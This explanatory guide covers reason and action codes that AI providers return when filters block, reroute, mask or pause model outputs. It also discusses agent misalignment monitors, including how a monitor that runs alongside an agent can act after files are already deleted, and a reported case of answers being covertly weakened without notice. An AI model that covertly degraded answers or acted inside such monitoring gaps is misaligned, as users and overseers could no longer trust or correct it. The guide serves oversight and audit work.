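# How to design reason codes for blocked and modified AI outputs

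## What a reason code is and who uses it

Companies that offer AI models to the public usually run software that checks requests and answers and can intervene. An *output intervention* occurs when a system blocks, cuts short, edits, delays or pauses what an AI model would have delivered, or sends the request to another model. A *reason code* is a value from a fixed list that identifies why the system intervened. It can be a word, such as "cyber", or a number, such as 56562880, which Google Cloud's image service uses when a filter blocks a generated picture as violent.

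The list has to be fixed so that people can count the values and write software that acts on them. An explanation written for a single block may be clearer, but the provider can reword it at any time. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes a short category value paired with a readable explanation. It advises programmers to display the explanation but not write software that depends on its wording.

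### Where an intervention can occur

A question typed into, say, a bank's help window goes first to the deployer, the business that runs the window. The deployer usually adds its own instructions and documents, then forwards everything to the provider, the company that runs the model. The model writes its answer a word or so at a time, and many products show the words as they arrive, which is called streaming.

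The earliest place to intervene is before the model sees the request, usually with a classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a text belongs to some unwanted category. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes one that splits the text into sentences and scores each between 0 and 1. The deployer sets the threshold for flagging. At 0.1 the filter flags more harmful text but also more harmless text, at 0.9 it flags less of both, and at 1 it is off. Flagged input never reaches the model, and the user sees a fixed message that the system has rejected it.

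Early interventions can be milder than a block. LiteLLM, a program that businesses place between their products and the models, can reject a message containing a US social security number but only mask an e-mail address, so that the model answers a slightly different text from the one the user typed. OpenAI may delay a streamed answer while it runs extra checks. It can also bar a single end user of a deployer's product because of earlier conduct, after which every request under that person's identifier returns an error, regardless of its content. Material other than the user's own words can also trigger an intervention. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

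Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model that does so writes a refusal in place of an answer. This is a *model refusal*, whereas in a *classifier refusal* a separate filter makes the block. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists model refusals as standard text responses, with no marker, and Google Cloud's image service gives them the same finish reason, STOP, as any completed answer. A model refusal therefore gets no code unless a person or program reads the text and assigns one. Vague answers are even harder to log. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy called partial compliance, in which the response offers general information but leaves out the usable details and doesn't mention that it is withholding anything.

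Output filters act once the model has begun to write. Redpanda, another maker of software that sits between businesses and models, holds most streamed text in batches and releases each one after it passes the filter. If a batch fails, the user gets a preset message in its place and the stream ends, but the software does not recall the batches it has already sent. Some services then try a *fallback*, passing the declined request to another model to answer. In Anthropic's version, the second model continues from the unfinished text if the answer was streaming. Otherwise, the system drops that text and the second model starts over without seeing it.

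Deployers can add their own filters. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that lets a business choose topics to deny, words to ban and kinds of personal data to protect. The service checks the input, then the model's response, and either substitutes a message the business wrote in advance or masks the sensitive part. A bank could use it to block the topic of tax. A customer who asked about tax would then see a polite refusal, and might not be able to tell whether the bank or the model's provider had blocked the answer.

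According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. A request may therefore pass three checks and fail a fourth. If the reason code does not identify the failed check, its reader has to guess whose rule applied.

### A veterinary laboratory's question

Suppose a veterinary laboratory has an assistant built on a commercial model. The laboratory has set no filters of its own, but it has switched on fallback. During routine work, a technician asks how to store samples of a pathogen taken from sick cattle. The answer appears on the technician's screen as the model writes it, until the provider's output filter stops it partway through. The sentences already on the screen stay there. A second model from the same provider receives the question and the unfinished answer, and completes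 it from where the first model stopped. A line on the screen marks the change of model. The technician stores the samples, and nobody is harmed.

The laboratory is invented, but situations like this are common. Anthropic warns programmers that beneficial work in the life sciences can set off its biology filter, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. When the company launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology questions because it could not yet separate dangerous requests from useful ones with enough confidence. It narrowed the filter in August 2026, but the filter still blocks some questions that are very likely benign, as a safety margin.

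### The parts of a record

An *action code* is a value from a fixed list that states what the system did to the technician's answer. It needs a separate field from the reason because the action and the reason vary independently. Anthropic may send a flagged request to a less capable model or decline it outright, depending on the subject. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a biology question may wait for a check and then be answered. A single value such as "blocked for biology" would be accurate for only some of these events.

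The reason also has separate components, a *category* and a *ground*. The category is the subject matter, such as cyber harm or privacy. The ground is the rule relied on, which may be a law or the provider's own terms. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, and the company gives its commercial terms as the ground. A category can have more than one possible ground, since a request for working malware could violate both a provider's terms and criminal law. Most lists also have a *residual category*, such as "other", for cases that no named category fits.

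All of this goes into a *decision record*, the full log entry for one intervention. The reason code is one field in that record. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) identifies four uses for such a record. A reader should be able to explain the outcome, see the limits of what it establishes, work the decision out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. A reason code helps somewhat with explaining the outcome but does little for the other three uses. For example, the code "Biology" would not tell the technician which sentence triggered the filter or where to complain.

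Brandes reserves the term "reason code" for matters that can't be settled by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. An ordinary event log is enough for the rest. A filter's decisions seem to need reason codes, even though a program makes them, because of the safety margin. If a provider knowingly blocks questions that are probably harmless, people can dispute whether it should have blocked a given question.

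### Four texts about one event

The laboratory's case could leave traces in several documents, and arguments about whether a provider "disclosed" a block often confuse them.

Software writes the internal log entry first, at the moment of the intervention, and can include detail that no other text will contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and an identifier for the model or component involved.

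The notice to the user is much shorter. The technician gets one line about a change of model. A notice does not have to report a violation. For example, OpenAI tells users that a message about an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken its policies.

A statistical report adds up many log entries. Anthropic reported that its August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular block, such as the one in the laboratory's case, was right.

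An incident report follows only when someone believes an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did, so the technician's question would probably never lead to one. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include redacted logs and the exact version of the model and system, and that the company keep the complete logs for investigators who ask.

Information in one text can be missing from the next, sometimes by design. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to send users whose content they restrict a statement that explains how to seek redress, but Brandes found no field for this information in the public database that collects these statements.

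### What each reader needs

The user wants to rephrase the question or contest the block, and a subject label alone gives little help with either. OpenAI advises people with a blocked request to narrow its scope, and asks those who suspect a mistake to send the exact message they saw, the model, the time with its time zone, and the request ID if they have one. The request ID may matter more than the message's wording, since support staff can use it to find the log entry. If a retrieved file triggered the filter, as can happen with Claude, rewording the question will have no effect.

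How much users value reasons for their own sake is less clear. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses. Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Those refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so the result may not carry over to safety filters. Zheng and colleagues studied safety refusals with 480 participants and found that partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But partial compliance conceals the refusal, and people can be content with an answer when they don't know there is anything to contest. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor guide to what a notice should contain.

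Engineers read reason codes in bulk to find errors and choose fixes. Engineers at the deployer first have to notice an intervention, which can be difficult. Anthropic, for example, returns a classifier refusal as a successful response, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. The engineers then use the code to choose a fix. For most categories, Anthropic suggests retrying on another model, but it recommends changing the prompt when the prompt has asked the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Engineers at the provider look for harmless requests that the filter blocked, and the more specific the code is, the more it helps them.

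An auditor has to establish whether the codes are true, and so needs a way to trace each code to something outside the record, such as the text that the filter examined. As Brandes points out, a procedure that reads only the record cannot distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form, so a careful format is not enough. An incident analyst has a related need but cares more about the order of events: which component acted, on what input, and what had already reached the user by then. In the laboratory's case, an entry that recorded only the completed answer would not show that two models wrote it.

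Regulators mostly want to compare firms, so they need categories that mean the same thing at every firm and stay the same from year to year. A provider's engineers have good reasons to split and redraw their categories whenever a filter changes, so a list that suits one group will tend to frustrate the other.

The sharpest conflict is between the user's need to know and the provider's need to keep its filters working, and it became public in June 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its cybersecurity and biology filters visibly sent flagged requests to a less capable model. By contrast, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered requests connected with cutting-edge AI development, but in a deliberately weakened form and without notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.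 Critics said a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives. The company nonetheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to another model and that programmers would receive a reason. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

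The reversal settled who should be told, but the worry about probing was reasonable. A notice quoting the exact sentence behind the laboratory's interruption would help the technician ask again, and would help someone with worse intentions in the same way. A log entry does not carry that risk as long as only people the provider trusts can see it. Anthropic could have recorded a precise reason for every weakened answer even while users saw nothing, and an auditor with access to those entries could have checked the company's 0.03% estimate, which everyone else had to take on trust.

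## The codes AI providers return today

When a deployer's software sends a request to a model, the provider returns a set of named fields, including the text of the answer. The reply also has an HTTP status, a three-digit number that web servers use to report the result of a request. A status of 200 means the request succeeded, and one in the 400s means the server rejected it. Providers give reasons for interventions in both the fields and the status. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had published documentation for their codes by late 2026.

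### Anthropic's five categories and a null

Every successful reply from a Claude model contains a `stop_reason` field, which records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values. Six are routine, such as `end_turn` for a finished answer and `max_tokens` for an answer that reached the length limit. The seventh, `refusal`, marks a refusal by a classifier. In that case, a second field, `stop_details`, contains a category and a short explanation. For every other stop reason, `stop_details` is null (empty).

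Anthropic defines the categories as follows. The last column concerns requests that the filter stops before the model has written anything.

| Value | What the request does | Does the customer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Could enable cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| `bio` | Could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Could help develop competing AI models | Yes |
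| `reasoning_extraction` | Asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Falls under some other area of the usage policy | No |
| null | Does not map to a named category | No |

Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger every named category except `reasoning_extraction`. The words that trigger `reasoning_extraction` often come from the deployer. For example, a programmer might give the model a form with a "scratchpad" box to fill in before it answers. A user may then get a refusal without having done anything unusual, so an analyst would be wrong to read the code as a description of the user's behaviour.

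According to Anthropic, null is a permanent value, not a placeholder for a future category. When the category is null, the explanation is also null. The list therefore has two residual categories, null and `general_harms`. `general_harms` seems to cover whatever the usage policy forbids outside the named areas, so it is unclear which refusals would get a null. Anyone counting refusals by category should count the two separately.

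Anthropic's advice not to write software around the explanation looks sensible because the text has changed. A sample refusal in an earlier guide had the category `cyber` and an explanation that the filter had blocked the request under the company's Usage Policy. The current sample has the same category, but its explanation is only that the request could enable cyber harm. A program that searched for "Usage Policy" would have stopped working. The new explanation also leaves out the only ground the earlier sample gave for the block, which was the policy.

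The categories have changed too, though more slowly. An older version of Anthropic's documentation describes a refusal with no category or message. The earlier guide lists three categories (`cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`), and there are now five. On a chart of refusals over time, `general_harms` would appear suddenly, even if the filters had been blocking the same requests all along.

This list omits some of Anthropic's refusals, which come in three formats. Only classifier refusals get a `stop_reason` of `refusal`. A request that fails the input checks, which include a copyright check, returns an error with status 400, and a model refusal is ordinary text. To find every refusal, a deployer would have to count the `refusal` stop reasons, search the error log and read the answers. Batch requests need extra care because a refused item has the result type `succeeded`.

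### A bill that depends on the code

As the table shows, Anthropic charges for early refusals in some categories and not in others. It says the aim is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges in the three categories where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026, and it may change the list as it continues to measure. Once the model has begun to write, the customer pays for the input and any text already streamed, whatever the category. Under these rules, the veterinary laboratory would pay for its interrupted answer and again for the second model's work.

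The billing rule is only a weak public sign of how accurate the filters are, because a filter can have a low volume of false positives but a high rate. One that blocks 100 requests a day and gets 60 of them wrong produces few false positives in absolute terms, but it's still a bad filter. The rule also depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. Its biology filter blocks some probably harmless questions as a safety margin. If Anthropic doesn't count those, `bio` could qualify for billing while remaining a frequent nuisance to biologists. The documentation doesn't make clear whether they count.

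Now that billing depends on the code, a wrong value can produce a wrong charge as well as a wrong statistic. There is no evidence that this influences how Anthropic assigns categories, but an auditor with limited time might reasonably start with the billed categories.

### Google's two lists

Google's replies contain a block reason when a filter stops the prompt and a finish reason when the output stops. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* lists 8 block reasons and 17 finish reasons. Five of the finish reasons don't involve a content rule: `STOP` (a natural end), `MAX_TOKENS` (the length limit), `NO_IMAGE` (the model should have made an image but didn't), and two values for faulty attempts to use a software tool, `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` and `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`. The other finish reasons are listed below.

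| Value | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SAFETY` | Prompt, output | Possible violation of safety policies |
| `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Prompt, output | Possible prohibited content |
| `BLOCKLIST` | Prompt, output | Contains a term from a list of banned words |
| `MODEL_ARMOR` | Prompt, output | Model Armor, a separate Google screening product, made the block |
| `JAILBREAK` | Prompt | An attempt to get around the model's safeguards |
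| `SPII` | Output | Possible sensitive personal information |
| `RECITATION` | Output | Possible recitation from a source |
| `IMAGE_SAFETY` | Prompt, output | Unsafe for image generation, or an unsafe image |
| `IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT` | Output | Possible prohibited content in an image |
| `IMAGE_RECITATION` | Output | An image that may copy a source |
| `OTHER` | Prompt, output | A reason without its own value |
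| `IMAGE_OTHER` | Output | The same, for an image |
| Unspecified | Prompt, output | No reason given |

These values describe different kinds of things. `SPII` is a subject, `BLOCKLIST` is a method, `MODEL_ARMOR` is a product and `JAILBREAK` is a tactic. A prompt could be a jailbreak attempt and also contain a banned word, but the field holds only one value, and Google's definitions don't specify which to return. So a fall in `JAILBREAK` blocks might mean that there were fewer attempts or that deployers had lengthened their word lists.

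`OTHER` is even harder to interpret. Google says it may apply because of the prompt's language or because the prompt contains other harmful content. A question in an unsupported language can therefore get the same code as a harmful request that fits no named value. An analyst counting safety blocks will misclassify some prompts whether they include `OTHER` or leave it out.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the adjustable filters behind `SAFETY`, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each category, the filter produces two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the text is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Google keeps them separate because a text can score high on one and low on the other. The reply includes both scores, a level for each from `NEGLIGIBLE` to `HIGH`, and a flag on the category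 that caused the block.

In one of Google's samples, a filter has blocked an answer as dangerous content with a probability of 0.95 (`HIGH`) and a severity of 0.43 (`MEDIUM`). Deployers can set the threshold for each harm at low, medium or high, and by default the filter blocks an answer when either score reaches it. This answer would have been blocked at any of the three settings. The reply doesn't include the deployer's setting, which for a borderline text would fully explain why one business blocked it and another let it through.

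Many deployers will never see these scores, which are Google's most detailed record of an intervention. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the threshold defaults to `OFF`, and Google returns no ratings when the filters are off. Separate filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information stay on because deployers can't configure them.

Google also describes the same code differently in different places. Google's *FinishReason*, the reference for one of its client libraries (ready-made code for calling the service), lists 11 values instead of 17 and omits all the image ones. It defines `RECITATION` as meaning that the content may contain copyright violations, while the main reference mentions only recitation from a source, which may be legal. The Gemini API's error list uses yet another format. Its codes for blocked generation include a lower-case `safety`, and Google advises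 programmers who receive one of these codes to modify the input and retry.

One log can contain codes from two companies. Businesses can use Claude through Google's cloud, and Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter there that checks images in requests for suspected child sexual abuse material. This filter is separate from Anthropic's and returns Google's block reason, not Anthropic's `refusal`. One of the two sample replies misspells the value as `PROHIBTED_CONTENT`. The error may be only in the documentation, but if the live service has it too, software that looks for the correct spelling will miss some of the most serious blocks.

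### Numbers for pictures and videos

Google has a second scheme for images, numeric support codes, which Google Cloud sorts into 13 categories. Seven categories have different codes for prompts and generated images, so a violent prompt gets 61493863 and a violent image gets 56562880. Five apply at only one stage, such as "Toxic" for prompts and "People/Face" for images. The remaining category, "Celebrity or child", uses 64151117 at both stages.

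Giving each stage its own number lets one value record both the category and the stage of a block. Engineers can then see whether most violence blocks come from prompts, in which case the users' requests need attention, or from pictures, in which case the model is producing violence that a prompt filter didn't catch. The numbers are less helpful within a stage, because "Sexual" and the residual category "Other" each have two for pictures, with no indication of how they differ.

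The filter returns "Child" when a picture or prompt includes a child and the deployer's settings or permissions don't allow children, so a picture of a birthday party could trigger it. Someone who reads only the category names could wrongly take it to mean child abuse. "People/Face" likewise reflects a setting in the deployer's request. Neither code is evidence that anybody tried to make something harmful.

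The same numbers also appear in the documentation for Veo, Google's video model, but some have different meanings there. For video, Google lists 64151117 as a general "Video safety violation" and 63429089 as "Prohibited content", although 63429089 means "Sexual" for a picture. A number can also apply to a different stage of the process. In the image list, 15236754 marks a finished picture of a celebrity, but in the Veo documentation's sample message it is the code for rejecting an image that the user supplied. A log therefore has to record which product issued the number, or a later reader may look it up in the wrong list.

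Veo can also block output without returning a code. Google tells programmers that if they get fewer videos than they asked for, a filter has blocked the rest.

### OpenAI's errors and alerts

OpenAI's documented codes for these interventions are errors, and several concern a customer's standing more than any one answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the error `cyber_policy`, which applies to models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. For most customers, it means that OpenAI has temporarily revoked their access because suspicious activity in their traffic passed a threshold. Customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI doesn't keep, can also get the error for a single request that a classifier flags as suspicious.

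This makes counts of the errors hard to interpret. A hundred errors could come from a hundred suspicious requests, or from one revocation followed by a hundred mostly innocent requests. The person who receives the error may also not be the person who caused it. If deployers send OpenAI a *safety identifier*, a stable label for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these labels, it may suspend the whole organisation. Suspensions last seven days, but a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to end one early.

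For biology and chemistry, OpenAI describes a different process. Checks introduced with GPT-5 sort requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning e-mail, and if it continues for longer than a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. When OpenAI bars a single end user, the error is `identifier blocked`. Unlike `cyber_policy`, that message doesn't indicate the subject, so a deployer has to find out what the user did from another source. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

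The most unusual of OpenAI's codes concern the AI's conduct instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. It reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions before doing something consequential, and it can stop the conversation. Each alert has one of four types:

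- `potentially_unintended_data_transfer`
- `potentially_unintended_data_access`
- `potentially_unintended_destructive_activity`
- `other`

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields, including the type, the time, the model, a readable reason, and identifiers for the alert, the request and the response. The reason adds very little because OpenAI derives it from the type. For a data access alert, the reason is "Potentially unintended data access", and under zero data retention it is null.

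The ninth field (`object`) labels the record as an alert. A value of true in `request_paused` means that OpenAI registered a block, but despite the field's name, it doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The monitor works alongside the agent, not ahead of it, so the agent may have finished deleting files by the time the block takes effect.

When the monitor blocks a request before streaming begins, the software receives a status 403 error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The name is unfortunate because, according to OpenAI, a flag doesn't establish that the user violated a policy or that the agent disobeyed, only that somebody should review what the agent did. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives ChatGPT users the same reassurance. The word "potentially" in the alert types fits the monitor's evidence much better, but a regulator who received a table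 of error codes would see these blocks listed as violations.

An absence of alerts is weak evidence that a deployer's agents have behaved well. OpenAI monitors requests through its newer interface, the Responses API, but can stop a conversation automatically only if the deployer preserves the conversation's context in certain ways. It doesn't apply this monitor to requests through Chat Completions, another of its interfaces, so a deployer that uses only Chat Completions will receive no alerts whatever its agents do. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

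### Microsoft reports what it did not block

Microsoft hosts models from OpenAI and others on its Foundry service and adds its own filters, which return a separate result for each kind of content. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the result contains a severity level (`safe`, `low`, `medium` or `high`) and a `filtered` flag, which is true if the service blocked the content. Other detectors have no severity levels and report whether they detected anything and whether the service filtered it. The personal information detector also reports whether the service redacted the text.

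When this reporting is on, the service returns the results even if it has blocked nothing. In Microsoft's sample reply, the answer goes through in full, all four harms are rated `safe`, and the detector for protected code has found a match in a public repository. The record shows `detected` as true and `filtered` as false, and gives the repository's address and licence. This scheme separates findings from actions more clearly than those of the other three companies. It also lets an auditor check what the filters detected but let through, which a list of blocks wouldn't show.

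Separate results also suit Microsoft's categories, which overlap. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* includes some form of bullying under hate, violence and self-harm. A single reason field would require choosing one of these categories. With separate results, all three can have a severity level at once. However, the total number of `filtered` flags may exceed the number of blocked answers.

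The reply shows in two ways whether the prompt or the answer was blocked. It groups the results for each separately, and it returns a status 400 error for a blocked prompt but status 200 with the finish reason `content_filter` for a blocked answer. However, Microsoft's sample error for a blocked prompt reads "The response was filtered", which is another reason not to rely on the readable text. For agents, Microsoft can also check what the agent sends to a tool and what the tool sends back.

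Microsoft documents an error code that the other schemes lack, `content_filter_error`. If the filter is down or too slow, the service still delivers the answer, but with this code and a message that the contents are not filtered. Without the code, an unchecked answer would look the same as one that passed the filter.

Deployers choose the threshold for each harm and can replace a whole set of filters for a single request, but the sample reply doesn't include the rule or name the set of filters that applied. Even a reader who finds the settings may misunderstand them, because the threshold called "High" flags only the most severe content, yet Microsoft's overview labels it the most restrictive. Under Microsoft's severity definitions, `safe` is the only level that the service never filters.

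### Commercial rules in a safety count

Anthropic's `frontier_llm` sits in the same list as `cyber` and `bio`, though its ground is the company's commercial terms. Suppose a provider with this list makes 1,000 refusals in a month (the figures are invented):

| Category | Refusals |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | 300 |
| `bio` | 200 |
| `general_harms` | 100 |
| `frontier_llm` | 250 |
| `reasoning_extraction` | 100 |
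| null | 50 |

If the provider announces 1,000 safety blocks, a quarter of them protect it from competitors. The first three rows contain 600 blocks made for safety. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the 100 `reasoning_extraction` refusals, which may be partly commercial because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. The 50 nulls could have any cause. The number of actual safety blocks is therefore between 600 and 750, but readers can work that out only if the provider publishes the breakdown.

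Counting blocks under the rule on competing models as "safety blocks" distorts trends more than totals. If the provider tightened that rule and changed nothing else, its count of safety blocks would rise, and a newspaper might report that users had become more dangerous. The company could reply, perhaps rightly, that limiting help with powerful AI models is a safety measure as well as a commercial one. The category can't settle that argument because it records the subject of the request, not the ground for the block. A separate field for the ground would at least show which rule the provider relied on.

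The other companies' codes also mix purposes. Google has image and video codes for celebrities and third-party content, and its `RECITATION` code is for copying. Microsoft has detectors for protected text and code, and a groundedness detector that tests accuracy by checking whether the supplied documents support an answer. An analyst can separate these in Microsoft's detailed results, but a dashboard that counts only the finish reason `content_filter` will group song lyrics with threats.

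### What each scheme records

Each company would record the laboratory's question about pathogen samples differently. Anthropic would record `bio` and repeat it in the marker for the change of model. Google would probably use `SAFETY`, with a high score for dangerous content if the deployer had turned the filters on. OpenAI's guidance on biology describes delays, stopped requests and blocked users, but no biology code equivalent to `cyber_policy`. None of Microsoft's four harm categories is about biology, so its filters might well let the answer through and report `safe` for each category. If a regulator compared the four companies' counts of biology blocks, the differences would mostly come from their different lists of codes and categories.

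None of the schemes returns the specific rule behind a block, and only Google's text filters report confidence. Providers mostly explain how to appeal in their documentation, not in the reply. Anthropic, for example, asks customers to contact its support team if they believe a request was wrongly blocked.

| | Anthropic | Google, text | Google Cloud, image numbers | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
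| Category | Five values or null | One value from a mixed list; ratings for four harms | 13 categories | `cyber_policy`; three alert types plus `other` | A separate result for each |
| Stage | No field; an empty answer implies an early block | Separate fields for prompt and output | Usually implied by the number | No field | Separate results for prompt and output |
| Severity | No | Level and score, if filters are on | No | No | Four levels, for four harms |
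| Rule | Not in the reply | No | No | "Policy" in the code's name, without a clause | No |
| Detector | A classifier, unnamed | Sometimes, as with `MODEL_ARMOR` | No | Implied by the code | Implied by the result's name |
| Confidence | No | Level and score, if filters are on | No | No, apart from "potentially" in alert types | No |
| Route of appeal | Support, with the request ID | None given with the codes | None given with the codes | Support; no unblocking of individual identifiers | Azure Support |

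## Recording what was done to the output

Redpanda's filters can mask an email address in a model's answer by replacing it with `{EMAIL}`. The same rule and reason can then produce either a reply or an error, depending on the caller. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, a person in a chat window gets the masked text as an ordinary reply. An AI agent that makes the same call gets a 403 error with the masked text inside the error message, and its software records the step as failed.

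The action taken can also differ from the one the business chose. If a business sets Redpanda to "anonymize" personal data in prompts, a model running on Amazon Bedrock receives a masked prompt, but with other providers Redpanda blocks the whole prompt. A log that copied the setting would record a mask in both cases. The action code should therefore describe what happened to the text, which can't be inferred from the reason or the setting.

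AWS's *Guardrails*, a reference for chatbot rules, gives each rule one part for detection (a text pattern, a keyword list or a model acting as judge) and another for enforcement, with the actions `mask`, `modify`, `route` and `flag`. The actions are less clearly separated, since `modify` can replace an answer with "I can't help with that", have a model write a new answer, or change the answer and then send the conversation elsewhere. A user would experience these as a refusal, an edit and a transfer.

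### Ten action codes

A more useful list would sort actions by how they affect the person or program waiting for the answer. Each code also needs evidence that a reader can check.

| Action code | What happened | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| `block_before_output` | The user received none of the answer | How much the model had already written |
| `stop_midway` | The user received only the beginning | Where the delivered text ends |
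| `redact` | The system masked or removed parts and passed on the rest | Number and type of spans, and whether they were in the prompt or the answer |
| `rewrite` | The system changed the answer's wording or substance | Both versions, and what produced the new one |
| `add_warning` | The user received the whole answer with a caution | The warning's text |
| `reroute` | Another model, a person or a scripted flow answered | The model requested and whoever answered |
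| `delay` | The answer waited for an extra check | Length of the wait and the check's result |
| `pause_agent` | The system halted an agent's task | The last action the agent completed, and whether it really stopped |
| `suspend_access` | The system refused later requests because of earlier ones | Who lost access, from when to when, and the records that led to it |
| `would_have_acted` | A rule matched in monitoring mode, and the text went through unchanged | The action the rule would have taken |

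`block_before_output` applies when the user received none of the model's answer, even if the model had written a full page before a filter withheld it. The field should also accept several codes, listed in the order the actions happened. A filter can stop an answer midway and then reroute the question, and a single code would record only one of those actions.

A single decision, such as OpenAI revoking access, can cause errors on many later requests. If each error links to the same `suspend_access` record, an analyst can count the decision once and still see how many requests it affected.

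### How Anthropic records a fallback

Anthropic's fallback has the same structure, with one refusal that can determine who answers a long series of later questions. When Anthropic handles the retry on its own servers, the record builds up as follows:

1. The deployer's software sends a request to one model, such as Claude Fable 5, with a `fallbacks` setting. The setting either leaves the choice of substitute to Anthropic or lists up to three models.
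2. A classifier declines the request, and the service runs it on the substitute. Overloads and server errors don't trigger this step.
3. The deployer gets a single reply. Its `model` field contains the name of the model that answered.
4. Inside the reply, a `fallback` block marks the handoff. It identifies the two models and contains a trigger, which consists of the type `refusal` and a category such as `cyber`.
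5. A list called `usage.iterations` gives every attempt with its token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In Anthropic's sample, Fable 5 appears as a `message` with 0 output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a `fallback_message` with 264.

The sample's stop reason is `end_turn`, and its `stop_details` is null. A deployer that counts only `refusal` stop reasons will miss every refusal after which a substitute answered. Only the handoff block in the reply records the category.

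The list of attempts is also easy to misread. If every model declines, the last one still appears as a `fallback_message`, so that entry shows only that a substitute ran. When the answer isn't streamed, the handoff block comes first even if the filter stopped the model midway, so only the declined attempt's token count shows whether the model had written anything. When the answer is streamed, the opening event names the original model. If a filter then stops that model midway, software that saves the name from that event will record the wrong model.

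For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic stores which model answered. Later requests in the conversation that include the `fallbacks` setting go straight to that model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and uses it to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would predictably decline again. The later replies contain no handoff block, because no model declined anything on those turns. An analyst can recognise them by the substitute's name in the `model` field and a `fallback_message` entry with no `message` entry for the requested model.

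Suppose a user asks 20 questions in an hour and the filter declines the third. The substitute answers that question and the 17 after it, even if the later ones are about something like the layout of a table. The log contains only one handoff block, so an analyst who counted the blocks would conclude that the system had rerouted 5% of the answers instead of 90%. If the twelfth answer contained a serious mistake, an investigator who saw no handoff block for it might blame a model that never received the question.

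The number of handoff blocks isn't a reliable count of conversations either. Sticky routing is best-effort, so the service may try the original model again at any time and produce another block. The number can also fall when the substitute model is overloaded, because Anthropic then returns the refusal without attempting a fallback.

Anthropic advises deployers to log one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a substitute. This records the later turns, but not why a substitute answered them. Adding a `reroute` code and the identifier of the original refusal to each later turn's event would let an analyst count decisions and affected answers separately.

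### Masking that changes nothing

A masking rule can find a match and still leave the text unchanged. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes AISIX, another program that businesses place between their products and the models. When a deployer sends Claude's earlier reasoning back to it, the reasoning is in a signed block, and any edit would invalidate the signature, so if a masking rule finds a phone number there, AISIX forwards the number unchanged. With another message format, AISIX masks the readable summary of the reasoning but sends an encrypted copy to the provider intact.

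The span count in a `redact` entry should therefore be the number of spans replaced, not the number matched. That count still wouldn't reveal the encrypted copy, so the record also needs a note of any part the filter couldn't read.

Deciding how much of the original text to keep is harder. AWS's event log stores the answer before and after the rule acted, and its sample entry shows a full e-mail address next to the masked version. An auditor can check the mask, but the log holds the data that the rule was meant to remove. AISIX records counts and leaves out the matched text. That is safer for the user, but an auditor can't tell whether the rule matched a real address or a harmless string that looked like one. Redpanda warns that such false matches can happen with code and other structured data. Keeping counts in the general log and the original text under tighter access would probably protect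 the user and still let an auditor check the rule.

### Monitoring mode

Businesses often try out a new rule in monitoring mode, where it runs on real traffic and records its matches but changes nothing. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* lists the values `would_block`, `would_mask` and `would_mask_unsupported` for this mode. The last covers text that AISIX could not have masked even if the rule had been enforced. Without it, a trial would overstate how much protection the rule offers.

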